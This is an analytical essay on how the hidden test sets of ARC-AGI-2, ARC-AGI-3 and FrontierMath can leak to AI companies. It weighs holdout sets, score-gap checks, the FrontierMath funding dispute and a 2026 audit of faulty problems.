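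ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the rules harder. Its makers also removed every evaluation task that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and each game gets harder from level to level.

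| Set | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | ARC-AGI-3 environments | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | None | Developing a system |
| Public evaluation or demonstration | 120 | 25 | Checking a system (ARC-AGI-2); showing the format (ARC-AGI-3) |
| Semi-private | 120 | 55 | Testing companies' models; live contest scores (ARC-AGI-2) |
| Private | 120 | 55 | Ranking contest entries |

The figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues expected a system's scores on the three 120-task sets to differ by at most one percentage point if it had not overfitted.

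### Why testing a model exposes the questions

Companies such as OpenAI run their best models only on their own servers, so ARC Prize has to send each puzzle there. ARC Prize withholds the correct output grid, but this offers little protection. A strong model works out the answer on the company's server, and anyone who later found the stored puzzle could also solve it by checking possible rules against the demonstration pairs.

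With ARC-AGI-3, how much of the hidden test reaches a company's server depends on how well the model plays. ARC Prize runs the game and sends the model only the screens it reaches. A model that never finishes the first level never receives the others, so the early tests in March 2026 revealed very little. By the time a model wins a game, the company's server has received every level and produced a list of moves that solves the game.

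One evaluation can involve many runs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores for six levels of reasoning effort in each of two setups, or twelve runs through the same 55 environments. The number of companies has also grown. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 13 models from nine companies, dated between 7 October and 20 November 2026, all with scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. If each of nine companies had an independent 2% chance of accidentally keeping the tasks, the chance that at least one kept them would be 17%.

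### The defences in ARC Prize's policy

ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that the semi-private tasks may leak over time. Its main defence is the AI companies' promise of zero data retention, backed in some cases by confidentiality agreements. ARC Prize also works with the companies to prevent them from keeping data unintentionally. A company that means to keep its promise can still overlook a log or a backup, and an outside tester can't inspect its servers to check.

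The second defence is to test fewer models. ARC Prize chooses which models to run, and a company that sells access to its models must normally have revenue of more than $10 million a month. The reasoning is that such a company has paying customers who need a generally capable model, so it has less to gain from training for one test. This is only partly convincing, because a high score also has marketing value. Four leading AI companies quoted ARC-AGI scores when they released models in 2025. The selection rules and the $10,000 limit on the cost of a run are also flexible. All twelve Astra runs exceeded the limit, costing between $17,000 and $50,000 each.

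ARC Prize also turns off web search during its tests, because a model that searched the web could send parts of a hidden task to other websites. Systems submitted by outside developers may use the internet and call other companies' models, but ARC Prize rarely agrees to test a system that would send the tasks to a provider ARC Prize doesn't trust.

ARC Prize tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool, to limit the feedback they get from scores. But it does test unreleased models, and the deadline for publishing a result is 30 days after the model's release. If the company never releases the model, the policy sets no deadline. A company could therefore learn a model's score on the hidden tasks and drop the model without the public seeing the result, much as companies could on Arena. The policy doesn't specify how often a company may do this.

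The last defence is to replace the test about once a year. ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the news site Paktechstan. Replacing the test this often means that nobody can follow progress on a single scale for long.

### Reading the gap between public and semi-private scores

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores. Companies can train on the public tasks, so public scores should be inflated. If the gap between the two narrows over time, ARC Prize treats that as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

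A leak can narrow the gap between public and semi-private scores. Suppose a model solves 63% of the public tasks and 50% of the semi-private ones. Its maker then trains the next model on stored copies of the semi-private tasks, and the new model solves 82% of the public tasks and 80% of the semi-private ones. The leak has reduced the gap from 13 percentage points to 2.

But the gap also narrows when models simply improve. In the ARC-AGI-1 scores from 2024, most language models had odds of solving a public task that were between 1.5 and 1.9 times their odds of solving a semi-private one. If the ratio stays at 1.7 as models get better, the gap shrinks as follows:

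| Semi-private score | Public score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 13 |
| 80% | 87% | 7 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

The scores converge without any leak because neither can exceed 100%. Training on thousands of look-alike puzzles has a similar effect, since it raises both scores towards 100%.

A leak can also leave the gap unchanged, for instance if the company trains more heavily on the public tasks at the same time. ARC Prize could correct for the ceiling by comparing odds instead of percentage points, but near the top there are few mistakes left to compare. On two sets of 120 tasks, scores of 97% and 95% mean about four and six mistakes.

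A better check would be to write a new batch of tasks in the same way and see whether a model does worse on them than on the semi-private ones. If both sets had 120 tasks, a model that solves about 75% of tasks would have to score about 11 percentage points lower on the new set before chance became an unlikely explanation. Once used, the new tasks would also count as exposed.

ARC Prize also uses the gap between public and semi-private scores to decide whether to accept a score from an outside developer. The two scores must be within 10 points of each other for ARC-AGI-1, 3 points for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points for ARC-AGI-3. A small gap is reassuring here because an independent developer who has never received the semi-private tasks can't have trained on them, so similar scores suggest that the developer hasn't overfitted to the public tasks. But a small gap is suspicious when a company's servers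 have received both sets, because its model may have learned from both and so score equally well on them.

The 10-point band allows for the easier public tasks in ARC-AGI-1, and it would have excluded the 2020 winner, whose scores differed by 22 points. The 3-point band is too narrow for the size of the sets. For an honest system that truly solves 75% of such tasks, the standard error of the gap between two sets of 120 is

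√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 120) ≈ 5.6 points

so about 59% of such systems would miss the band by luck. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty and some tasks have more than one test grid. But an honest developer still has a good chance of failing. In ARC-AGI-3, each of the 25 public games counts for 4 points, so a 15-point band is less generous than it sounds.

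### How a promise of secrecy changed a score

Johan Land, an independent researcher, published a system for ARC-AGI-2 that ARC Prize tested on the semi-private tasks. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that it scored 72.9% on those tasks, a result announced on 3 February 2026. The system had scored 76.1% in Land's own test on the public evaluation tasks.

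The system collects up to 29 solutions to each puzzle from three companies' models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some come from a written description of the grids, some from a picture and some from a program that a model writes. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 read all the solutions together and choose the two final answers. Testing this system on hidden tasks therefore sends them to three companies.

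On the public tasks, the models that wrote programs could run them, look at the output and correct their mistakes. OpenAI's zero-data-retention mode disables this kind of tool use, so on the semi-private test the models had to write each program in one go, without seeing whether it worked. Because ARC Prize protected the tasks in this way, it tested a weaker version of the system than the one Land had run himself.

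It is hard to tell how much this lowered the score, because Land gives two other reasons for the drop. He had tuned the system on the public tasks, so it was likely to do somewhat worse on new ones, and OpenAI's service was unreliable during the semi-private test. Service problems had already affected the public run, in which only 2,216 of 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded. The semi-private run cost about twice as much per task as the public run, probably because of repeated requests.

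Chance is a fourth possible reason. A gap of 3.2 points is about four tasks out of 120, well within the standard error of 5.6 points. Land reasonably reads the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting, but on sets of this size, a loss of several points to overfitting would look much the same. He could not examine the question in detail because he did not have access to the records of the semi-private run.

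He could measure the effect of the missing tools by running the public tasks again without them. The tasks and service would then be the same in both runs, apart from day-to-day faults, and he could publish the results in full.

ARC Prize accepted Land's score, but under the current policy his gap would fall just outside the 3-point band. His case shows a practical problem with the band, because the secure setup can itself widen the gap between the two scores.

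### Gemini 3 and the colours of ARC

Late in 2025, while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize found a sign that the model had already been exposed to its puzzles. ARC Prize sends each grid to a model as rows of numbers, while people who solve the puzzles on its website see a fixed colour for each number. The model's reasoning named colours as well as numbers: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" (ARC Prize, 2025).

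Both colours were correct, although ARC Prize had not mentioned colours or named the test. If the model had picked two different colours at random from the ten in use, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of matching both numbers. It had almost certainly learned the colours from ARC material.

The public tasks use the same colours, and a model could have learned them from code or articles on the web, so this is no evidence that it had seen a hidden task. Nor does this show that Google had deliberately trained the model for the test. *ARC Prize 2025* says nobody at ARC Prize could tell whether the training was accidental or intentional, or how much it had raised scores.

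ARC Prize suspects more than ordinary contamination. Its launch paper for ARC-AGI-3 describes how a company could mass-produce training data. A model invents puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the company trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. The improved model then produces the next batch. After millions of puzzles, the model may have practised something close to nearly every hidden task.

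Contest entrants have openly used the first part of this method. NVARC, a team from the chip maker NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with a small model trained on many generated puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's size as 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The win shows that training on look-alike puzzles can help, but neither the win nor the colour names show that Google did the same.

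A company could settle much of this by disclosing whether it trained on generated ARC puzzles. Testers could also present the hidden puzzles in an unfamiliar format, for example by replacing the numbers with letters. A large fall in the score would suggest that the model relied on training with the usual format, but a small fall would be less informative because companies can train models on varied formats too.

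### Hidden games unlike the public ones

Part of the problem was that the ARC-AGI-2 sets were carefully matched. If public and hidden tasks are alike, a developer who generates thousands of puzzles from the public examples is also preparing for the hidden ones. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that designers should make hidden tasks different from anything they publish.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, while ARC-AGI-2 had 1,120 public tasks and 240 hidden ones. Many of the hidden games' mechanics don't appear in the public ones. Each new game also has to differ from earlier games. ARC Prize's designers checked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common.

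The paper includes a small experiment with harnesses, the software that sits between a model and a game and controls, for example, what the model remembers. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using only three public games, then tried these on the other games. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game it scored 0% with and without the harness, so a harness that helps in one kind of game may be useless in another.

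ARC Prize ranks companies' models only on the semi-private games and doesn't report public scores on its official leaderboard. It published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves made by people, to show how little a public score means.

This makes it harder to train on look-alike games, but it also means ARC Prize can't look for leaks by comparing scores on similar sets. If a model scores 60% on the public games and 40% on the hidden ones, it may have trained on the public games, or the hidden ones may just be different. Honest entrants also lose a way to check their work. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who came third in an early round of that year's contest, found that his results on the public games were a poor guide to his hidden score.

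Developers can still generate many kinds of games and hope that some resemble the hidden ones. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 from the official leaderboard, but it can't see what a company used to train a general-purpose model.

### Which set is harder?

ARC Prize has given opposite accounts of whether the public or hidden games are harder. In the April 2026 version of its paper, it said the hidden games were significantly harder than the public ones, for both people and AI systems. In its later testing policy, it says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that it expects higher scores on the semi-private set. It gives no reason for the change.

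Only one model has published scores on both sets in the same setup, and those scores support the paper. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol 13.3% on the public games, compared with an official score of 7.8%. That difference could still be chance. If scores on individual games had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible when a model fails most games and does well in a few, the standard error of the difference between a 25-game average and a 55-game average would be about 5 points. Familiarity with the public games could also have raised the public score.

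Perhaps the paper describes what the designers intended and saw in early tests, while the policy describes the scores of later models. The sets contain different kinds of games, so which set is harder can depend on the system. A weak model gets most of its points from games with easy openings, while a strong model solves nearly everything and scores lower on whichever set has the few games it does badly on, which may be the public one. This is a guess, and an error in the policy would explain the contradiction just as well.

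Which set is harder matters for spotting leaks. If the semi-private games are harder, a model that scores higher on them than on the public games should arouse suspicion, but under the policy, ARC Prize expects that result. ARC Prize could clear this up by publishing the human results for each set, since about ten people tried every game.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, with some adjustment for even numbers of players. If that number is h and a model needs a actions, the model's score for the level is

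(h / a)²

up to a limit slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and ARC Prize stops it when it has used five times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the game's score and the last is worth a third.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model would get that score by matching the human baseline on the first level of one of every 13 games and completing nothing else.

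Some of the difficulty came from ARC Prize's minimal harness, which gave every company's model the same instructions. OpenAI found that this harness threw away a model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game became too long. The model could still see its recent moves and short notes, but it had to work out much of the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

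ARC Prize replied that identical conditions made comparisons between companies fair, The Decoder reported. A common setup prevents a company from improving its score with special software, but it can handicap a model that its maker trained to work differently. In September, ARC Prize began reporting two scores. One comes from the Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to keep. The other comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that the company designed for its own model.

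The table combines figures from ARC Prize, OpenAI and Faisal:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 70.3% | 100% |

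Scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% with the minimal setup throughout, so that increase is the better measure of how much models improved. Astra scored 99.9% using its own memory features.

With the Provider Adapter harness, ARC-AGI-3 is saturated. The four models in the last column are within 2.5 points of each other, and a single game is worth 1.8 points. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six levels of reasoning effort, so the test no longer shows whether thinking longer helps. At its highest setting, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, and under the scoring rule a future model that needed only a quarter could hardly score higher.

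Astra's results suggest that it was working out the rules as it played, not relying on leaked games. A leak is possible, because the semi-private set had been going to companies' servers since March. But if Astra had learned winning moves in training, it should have been able to use them in both setups, and it scored 37 points lower when it could not keep its private reasoning. ARC Prize also published examples of Astra's notes, in which it invented a compact code to record the positions of objects and plan its moves. By November, models from three competing companies had scored above 97%, and a leak at one company would not explain the scores of the other two.

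Training on look-alike games is harder to rule out. A model that had practised on thousands of generated games would still need to remember what it learned while playing a new one, so it too would do worse without its private reasoning. OpenAI had studied the public games closely by July, but that is not evidence that it trained Astra on similar ones. The most likely explanation is that models became much better at learning unfamiliar games and that ARC Prize let them use their memory, though it is unknown how much practice contributed.

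ARC Prize doesn't explain how the retained reasoning fits with zero data retention. The company could, for example, send the reasoning back in encrypted form after each move, and ARC Prize could return it with the next screen. The company would then not need to store the reasoning, but ARC Prize would be holding material it couldn't read.

ARC-AGI-3 still has some use for comparing models. The top models' scores differ widely with the Standard harness, although the differences partly reflect how well each model takes notes. Smaller models score poorly, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%. But as a measure of how far the best systems lagged behind people, the test was useful only from March to September 2026.

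Not everyone found the games easy, either. ARC Prize included a game if at least two of about ten testers completed it, and OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

### The 2025 and 2026 contests

ARC Prize's contests provide scores on tasks that no AI company's server has received. Entrants submit programs that run on Kaggle without internet access.

The 15,154 entries in the 2025 contest produced about 50% more scores than the 10,000 that had worried the organisers of the earlier contests, but these scores were on the semi-private tasks. The contest page, also titled *ARC Prize 2025*, has a table of high scores with no label for the task set. They differ from the final private scores and are probably live scores on the semi-private tasks.

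| Team | Contest page | Final private score |
|---|---|---|
| Giotto.ai | 27.08% | Not among the winners |
| NVARC | Not in the top five | 24.03% |
| The ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% |

All three teams with two scores did worse on the private tasks. Either overfitting to the live scores or luck could have caused this. The largest drop, Barbadillo's 5.4 points, is only about one and a half times its standard error. NVARC is missing from the table, so the table may date from before the contest closed. If it does, the two columns show scores for different versions of the teams' programs. Giotto.ai's absence from the winners doesn't mean its score collapsed, because ARC Prize gives prizes only to teams that publish their code.

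The 2026 contest was far larger. ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 section with 91.25% on the private tasks, almost four times the previous year's winning score. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The winning organisation's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), confirms these figures and reports that 3,543 teams took part.

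Commercial models had reached similar scores on the semi-private tasks, where GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. The 4.6-point gap between GPT-6.2 and Chen's system could be chance, because the scores come from different sets of only 120 tasks each. Chen's result shows that a system can solve about nine tenths of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks without any of them having leaked to an AI company. GPT-6.2 may still have benefited from a leak, but it could have reached its score without one. Training on look-alike tasks could have helped both systems.

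In the ARC-AGI-3 section, 4,923 teams competed on the private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and Chen came second, 1.4 points behind. Entrants could build systems specially for these games. ARC Prize tries to keep such systems off its official leaderboard, so the entrants' scores are not directly comparable with those of the commercial models. But the private games had stayed off the companies' servers, and the winning program ran without internet access. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.

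## FrontierMath: a secret mathematics test that its funder could read

ARC Prize's hidden tasks reach an AI company only when ARC Prize tests that company's model. OpenAI could read most of the problems and solutions in FrontierMath, a hidden test of advanced mathematics, without waiting for a test, because it had paid for them and owned them. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, explained this publicly only in January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch AI withheld some solutions as a safeguard, but too few for it to detect anything except large-scale cheating. In 2026 an audit found errors in 42% of the problems, and hardly anyone outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have noticed them earlier.

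### What the problems are like

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath on 7 November 2024, when older mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the best models. More than 60 mathematicians took part, and experts vetted the problems. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes Tier 1 as roughly as hard as a difficult undergraduate or olympiad problem, Tier 2 as meant for advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 as similar to the exploratory research of someone starting a doctorate. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025. The contributors, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent several weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one problem.

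Tiers 1–3 originally had 300 problems and Tier 4 had 50. Epoch AI published ten of the 300 and two of the 50 as samples and bases its scores on the rest.

Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer. The model gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, regardless of its reasoning.

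A model can therefore earn the point without doing the mathematics the author had in mind. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, models had together solved three of the problems, and Sina reports that the solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, found that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

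Even when a problem is kept secret, someone may already have published most of its solution. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

### Who could read what

Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a statement issued during the dispute. OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the unpublished problems to anyone else. OpenAI also commissioned the harder problems that became Tier 4.

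The table shows OpenAI's access to the unpublished problems before the revision of June 2026, as Epoch AI described it:

| Part of the test | Problems | Could OpenAI read the problems? | Could OpenAI read the solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Yes | Yes |
| Tiers 1–3, holdout | 53 | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Tier 4, holdout | 20 | No | No |

In January 2025 Epoch AI was planning a holdout set of 50 problems for Tiers 1–3, and it ended up with 53. OpenAI couldn't train a model on Epoch AI's solutions to these problems, but it could have hired mathematicians to solve them or given its models extra practice in the same branches of mathematics. The Tier 4 holdout set prevents both, at least until Epoch AI starts testing models on it.

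Testing a company's model can send the secret problems to that company's servers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that staff entered the problems by hand in the web apps for GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, because the companies did not yet offer other access to these models. OpenAI's servers therefore received the 20 problems that Epoch AI was withholding from the company, as did Google's and xAI's servers.

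The models could also search the web during this test. Epoch AI considers that fair because the problems aren't public and looking up papers is allowed. But searching adds to the problems' exposure, and ARC Prize turns search off for that reason.

Epoch AI took more care with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, running it on another firm's servers for data security. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that those servers failed so often that Epoch AI scored the model on a random 100 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3. The smaller sample made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

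### The dispute of January 2025

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, when no earlier model had passed 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. This was the first public sign of a connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI did not yet mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could read them.

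Many of the mathematicians hadn't known either. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use them. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, wrote that six people who had contributed significantly didn't know that OpenAI would have access and other companies wouldn't. She said most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. TechCrunch quoted her post in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

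That complaint holds whether or not OpenAI misused the problems. Critics also doubted the score, because OpenAI might have trained o3 on the solutions or used the problems to compare versions of a model during development, which its competitors couldn't do. The second use is a form of privileged access. It can also cause adaptive overfitting, because a company that does its own scoring can run the test as many times as it likes.

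Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. A promise not to train doesn't rule out using the problems to choose between models. A written promise would have strengthened Epoch AI's legal position, but Epoch AI still couldn't have checked what OpenAI did on its own computers.

OpenAI's reply went further than the promise. Nat McAleese, who worked there, wrote on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. The dates lend this some support, because OpenAI's own tests may have used a version with 180 problems dated 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before the o3 announcement. That would have left little time to use the problems to guide o3's development, unless OpenAI had received many of them earlier.

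Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on a holdout set it was still developing. Besiroglu had given the impression that a separate set already existed. Epoch AI confirmed in its statement that the set was unfinished, so the main safeguard was not in place when OpenAI announced its record.

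Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests, and it got different results when it later tested OpenAI's models itself. It suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Any of these could change a score without dishonesty, but outsiders couldn't tell which explained the difference.

Epoch AI admitted that it had handled the disclosure badly. Its contract required OpenAI's permission before it could reveal the company's involvement. It asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for their work, but many of them never heard this. Besiroglu said Epoch AI should have pushed harder for openness, particularly towards the mathematicians.

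Epoch AI promised to inform future contributors about funding and data access before they start. It has since disclosed other payments, such as one from xAI for a test of its Grok 4 model. Better disclosure helps readers judge the risk of bias, but Epoch AI needed the holdout set to show whether OpenAI's access had affected its scores.

### What a 50-problem holdout set can detect

Suppose the holdout set has 50 problems, OpenAI has the solutions to 250 others, and an honest model can solve half the problems in each group. The standard error of the gap between its two scores is

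√( 0.25/50 + 0.25/250 ) ≈ 7.7 points

so only a gap above about 15 points stands out from chance. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 50 held-out problems. Even with an unlimited number of shared problems, the standard error would be 7.1 points.

A 15-point gap would require many memorised solutions. Suppose the model has memorised the solutions to 75 of the 250 shared problems and can solve half of the other 175 without memorisation. It scores 65% on the shared problems and 50% on the holdout set, and Epoch AI has only about an even chance of seeing a statistically significant gap. If the model has memorised 25 solutions, the expected gap is 5 points and Epoch AI will probably miss it.

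Wholesale cheating would be easy to catch. If o3 could solve only 2% of the problems itself and got the rest of its 25.2% score from leaked solutions, it would typically solve one of the 50 held-out problems. A model that could solve a quarter of such problems without leaks would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving one or none.

Epoch AI has published separate results for several later OpenAI models. The table comes from its posts on GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, all tested on the original version of FrontierMath.

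| Model | Part of the test | Solutions shared with OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. One would expect a gap in this direction if OpenAI had trained on those problems, but the gap is only 1.3 times its standard error. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 5 points higher on the held-out problems to 25 points higher on the shared ones.

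On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that Epoch AI had withheld. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's results gave no evidence of overfitting and called neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps significant. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, Fisher's exact test gives about a 3% chance of a split at least as lopsided as GPT-5.2 Pro's, and about 7% for GPT-5.4 Pro's. The models' results aren't independent evidence, because successive models tend to solve the same problems.

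The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier for AI systems, in which case the comparison could hide overfitting. Suppose a model that had memorised no solutions would solve 10% of the shared problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Memorising solutions could raise the first figure to 25%, and the model would still score lower on the problems OpenAI had seen.

Scores from other companies' models would help interpret the gap. If a Claude or Gemini model, whose maker had none of the solutions, also scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, difficulty would explain it. If the other models scored 45 points higher, OpenAI's smaller gap would look suspicious. With only 48 problems, this comparison would also be imprecise.

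The high failure rate of OpenAI's models is better evidence in the company's favour. GPT-5.4 Pro got 21 of the 28 shared Tier 4 problems wrong, and nearly half of the 237 in Tiers 1–3. The model should have done much better if OpenAI had trained it heavily on the solutions. These failures don't rule out the milder possibility that OpenAI used the problems to choose between versions of its models.

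### Errors in 42% of the problems

In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found an error in one Tier 4 problem and another in the marking program for a second. It corrected the scores of the affected models.

The trouble turned out to be far more widespread. Sina reports that OpenAI, while running tests, found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, and that Epoch AI then began an independent audit. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed them one by one. On 12 June 2026 it released a revised version:

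| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 corrected or removed problems make up 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores were higher after the revision, while the rankings stayed similar.

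A flawless system would have scored only 57% if it had lost the point on all 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3. The real maximum was probably higher, because a model could sometimes guess what the author had meant. But GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was still probably much closer to the maximum than readers could have known. The faulty problems mattered far more than sampling error, which is only about 3 points on 290 problems.

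They also cast doubt on an earlier estimate of how much of the test was within reach of AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined the results of many runs. Together, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems, but only one of those problems had not been solved by any other run in the analysis. Extra attempts seemed to be reaching a limit. Faulty problems presumably accounted for part of that limit, because a model would get no credit for them however often it found the right solution.

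The errors may have affected the holdout comparison. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If most of the 19 were among those it had shared with OpenAI, this would help explain why OpenAI's models did worse on the shared problems.

Epoch AI was best placed to find the errors earlier because it had every problem and solution, along with the models' answers. It could have rechecked an official answer whenever several strong models from different companies agreed on a different one. This method was of limited use while models could solve only a few problems, but Epoch AI could also have asked mathematicians to recheck a random sample. In a sample of 50, they would have found about 21 faulty problems.

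OpenAI could also have checked most of the solutions, and it eventually reported problems. Google, Anthropic and independent researchers did not have the solutions, so the access that had caused the dispute also gave FrontierMath its only substantial check by an outside organisation.

Epoch AI could reasonably object that publishing the problems would have spoiled them. Contamination would probably have followed, and each Tier 4 problem had taken its writers weeks. Publication also doesn't ensure that people find mistakes quickly. One of the ten public problems from Tiers 1–3 also contained an error, and Epoch AI corrected it only in January 2026, about eleven months after the date of the public set. Several models had been solving the problem as written without getting credit.

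This objection is much weaker against confidential review. Epoch AI could have asked a second group of mathematicians to solve problems without seeing the official solutions, then compared the answers. Checking all 350 problems this way would have been expensive, because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days or weeks, but a sample would have been affordable. Epoch AI could also have offered other AI companies the same access as OpenAI, so that more people had a reason to look for mistakes. But that would have required OpenAI's written permission and exposed the problems to more people.

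The incorrect official answers could now help to settle whether OpenAI trained its models on FrontierMath problems. A model that solves a problem correctly will not normally give an incorrect official answer, so one that does may have seen the key. Epoch AI could count how often OpenAI's older models gave incorrect official answers to shared problems and to held-out ones. A model may occasionally make the same mistake as a problem's author, but that should happen about as often in both groups, and with other companies' models as well.

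### GPT-6 Astra solves 40 of 41

On the original version of Tier 4, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro and then 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. When Epoch AI released the revised version in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88%. Part of that jump came from correcting the problems and part from better models.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model's score as 97.6%. The revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, of which two are public, so 41 count towards the score, and 40 out of 41 is 97.6%. Most of the other figures in OpenAI's table also fit a total of 41. Claude Fable 5's 87.8% corresponds to 36 problems and Claude Opus 5's 73.2% to 30. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% is slightly higher than the 82.9% that 34 problems would give, possibly because of rounding.

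OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, which can raise the result slightly by chance. OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its API, but it doesn't say who tested Astra on FrontierMath. If Epoch AI still withholds some Tier 4 problems, Epoch probably ran the test, as it had for GPT-5.4.

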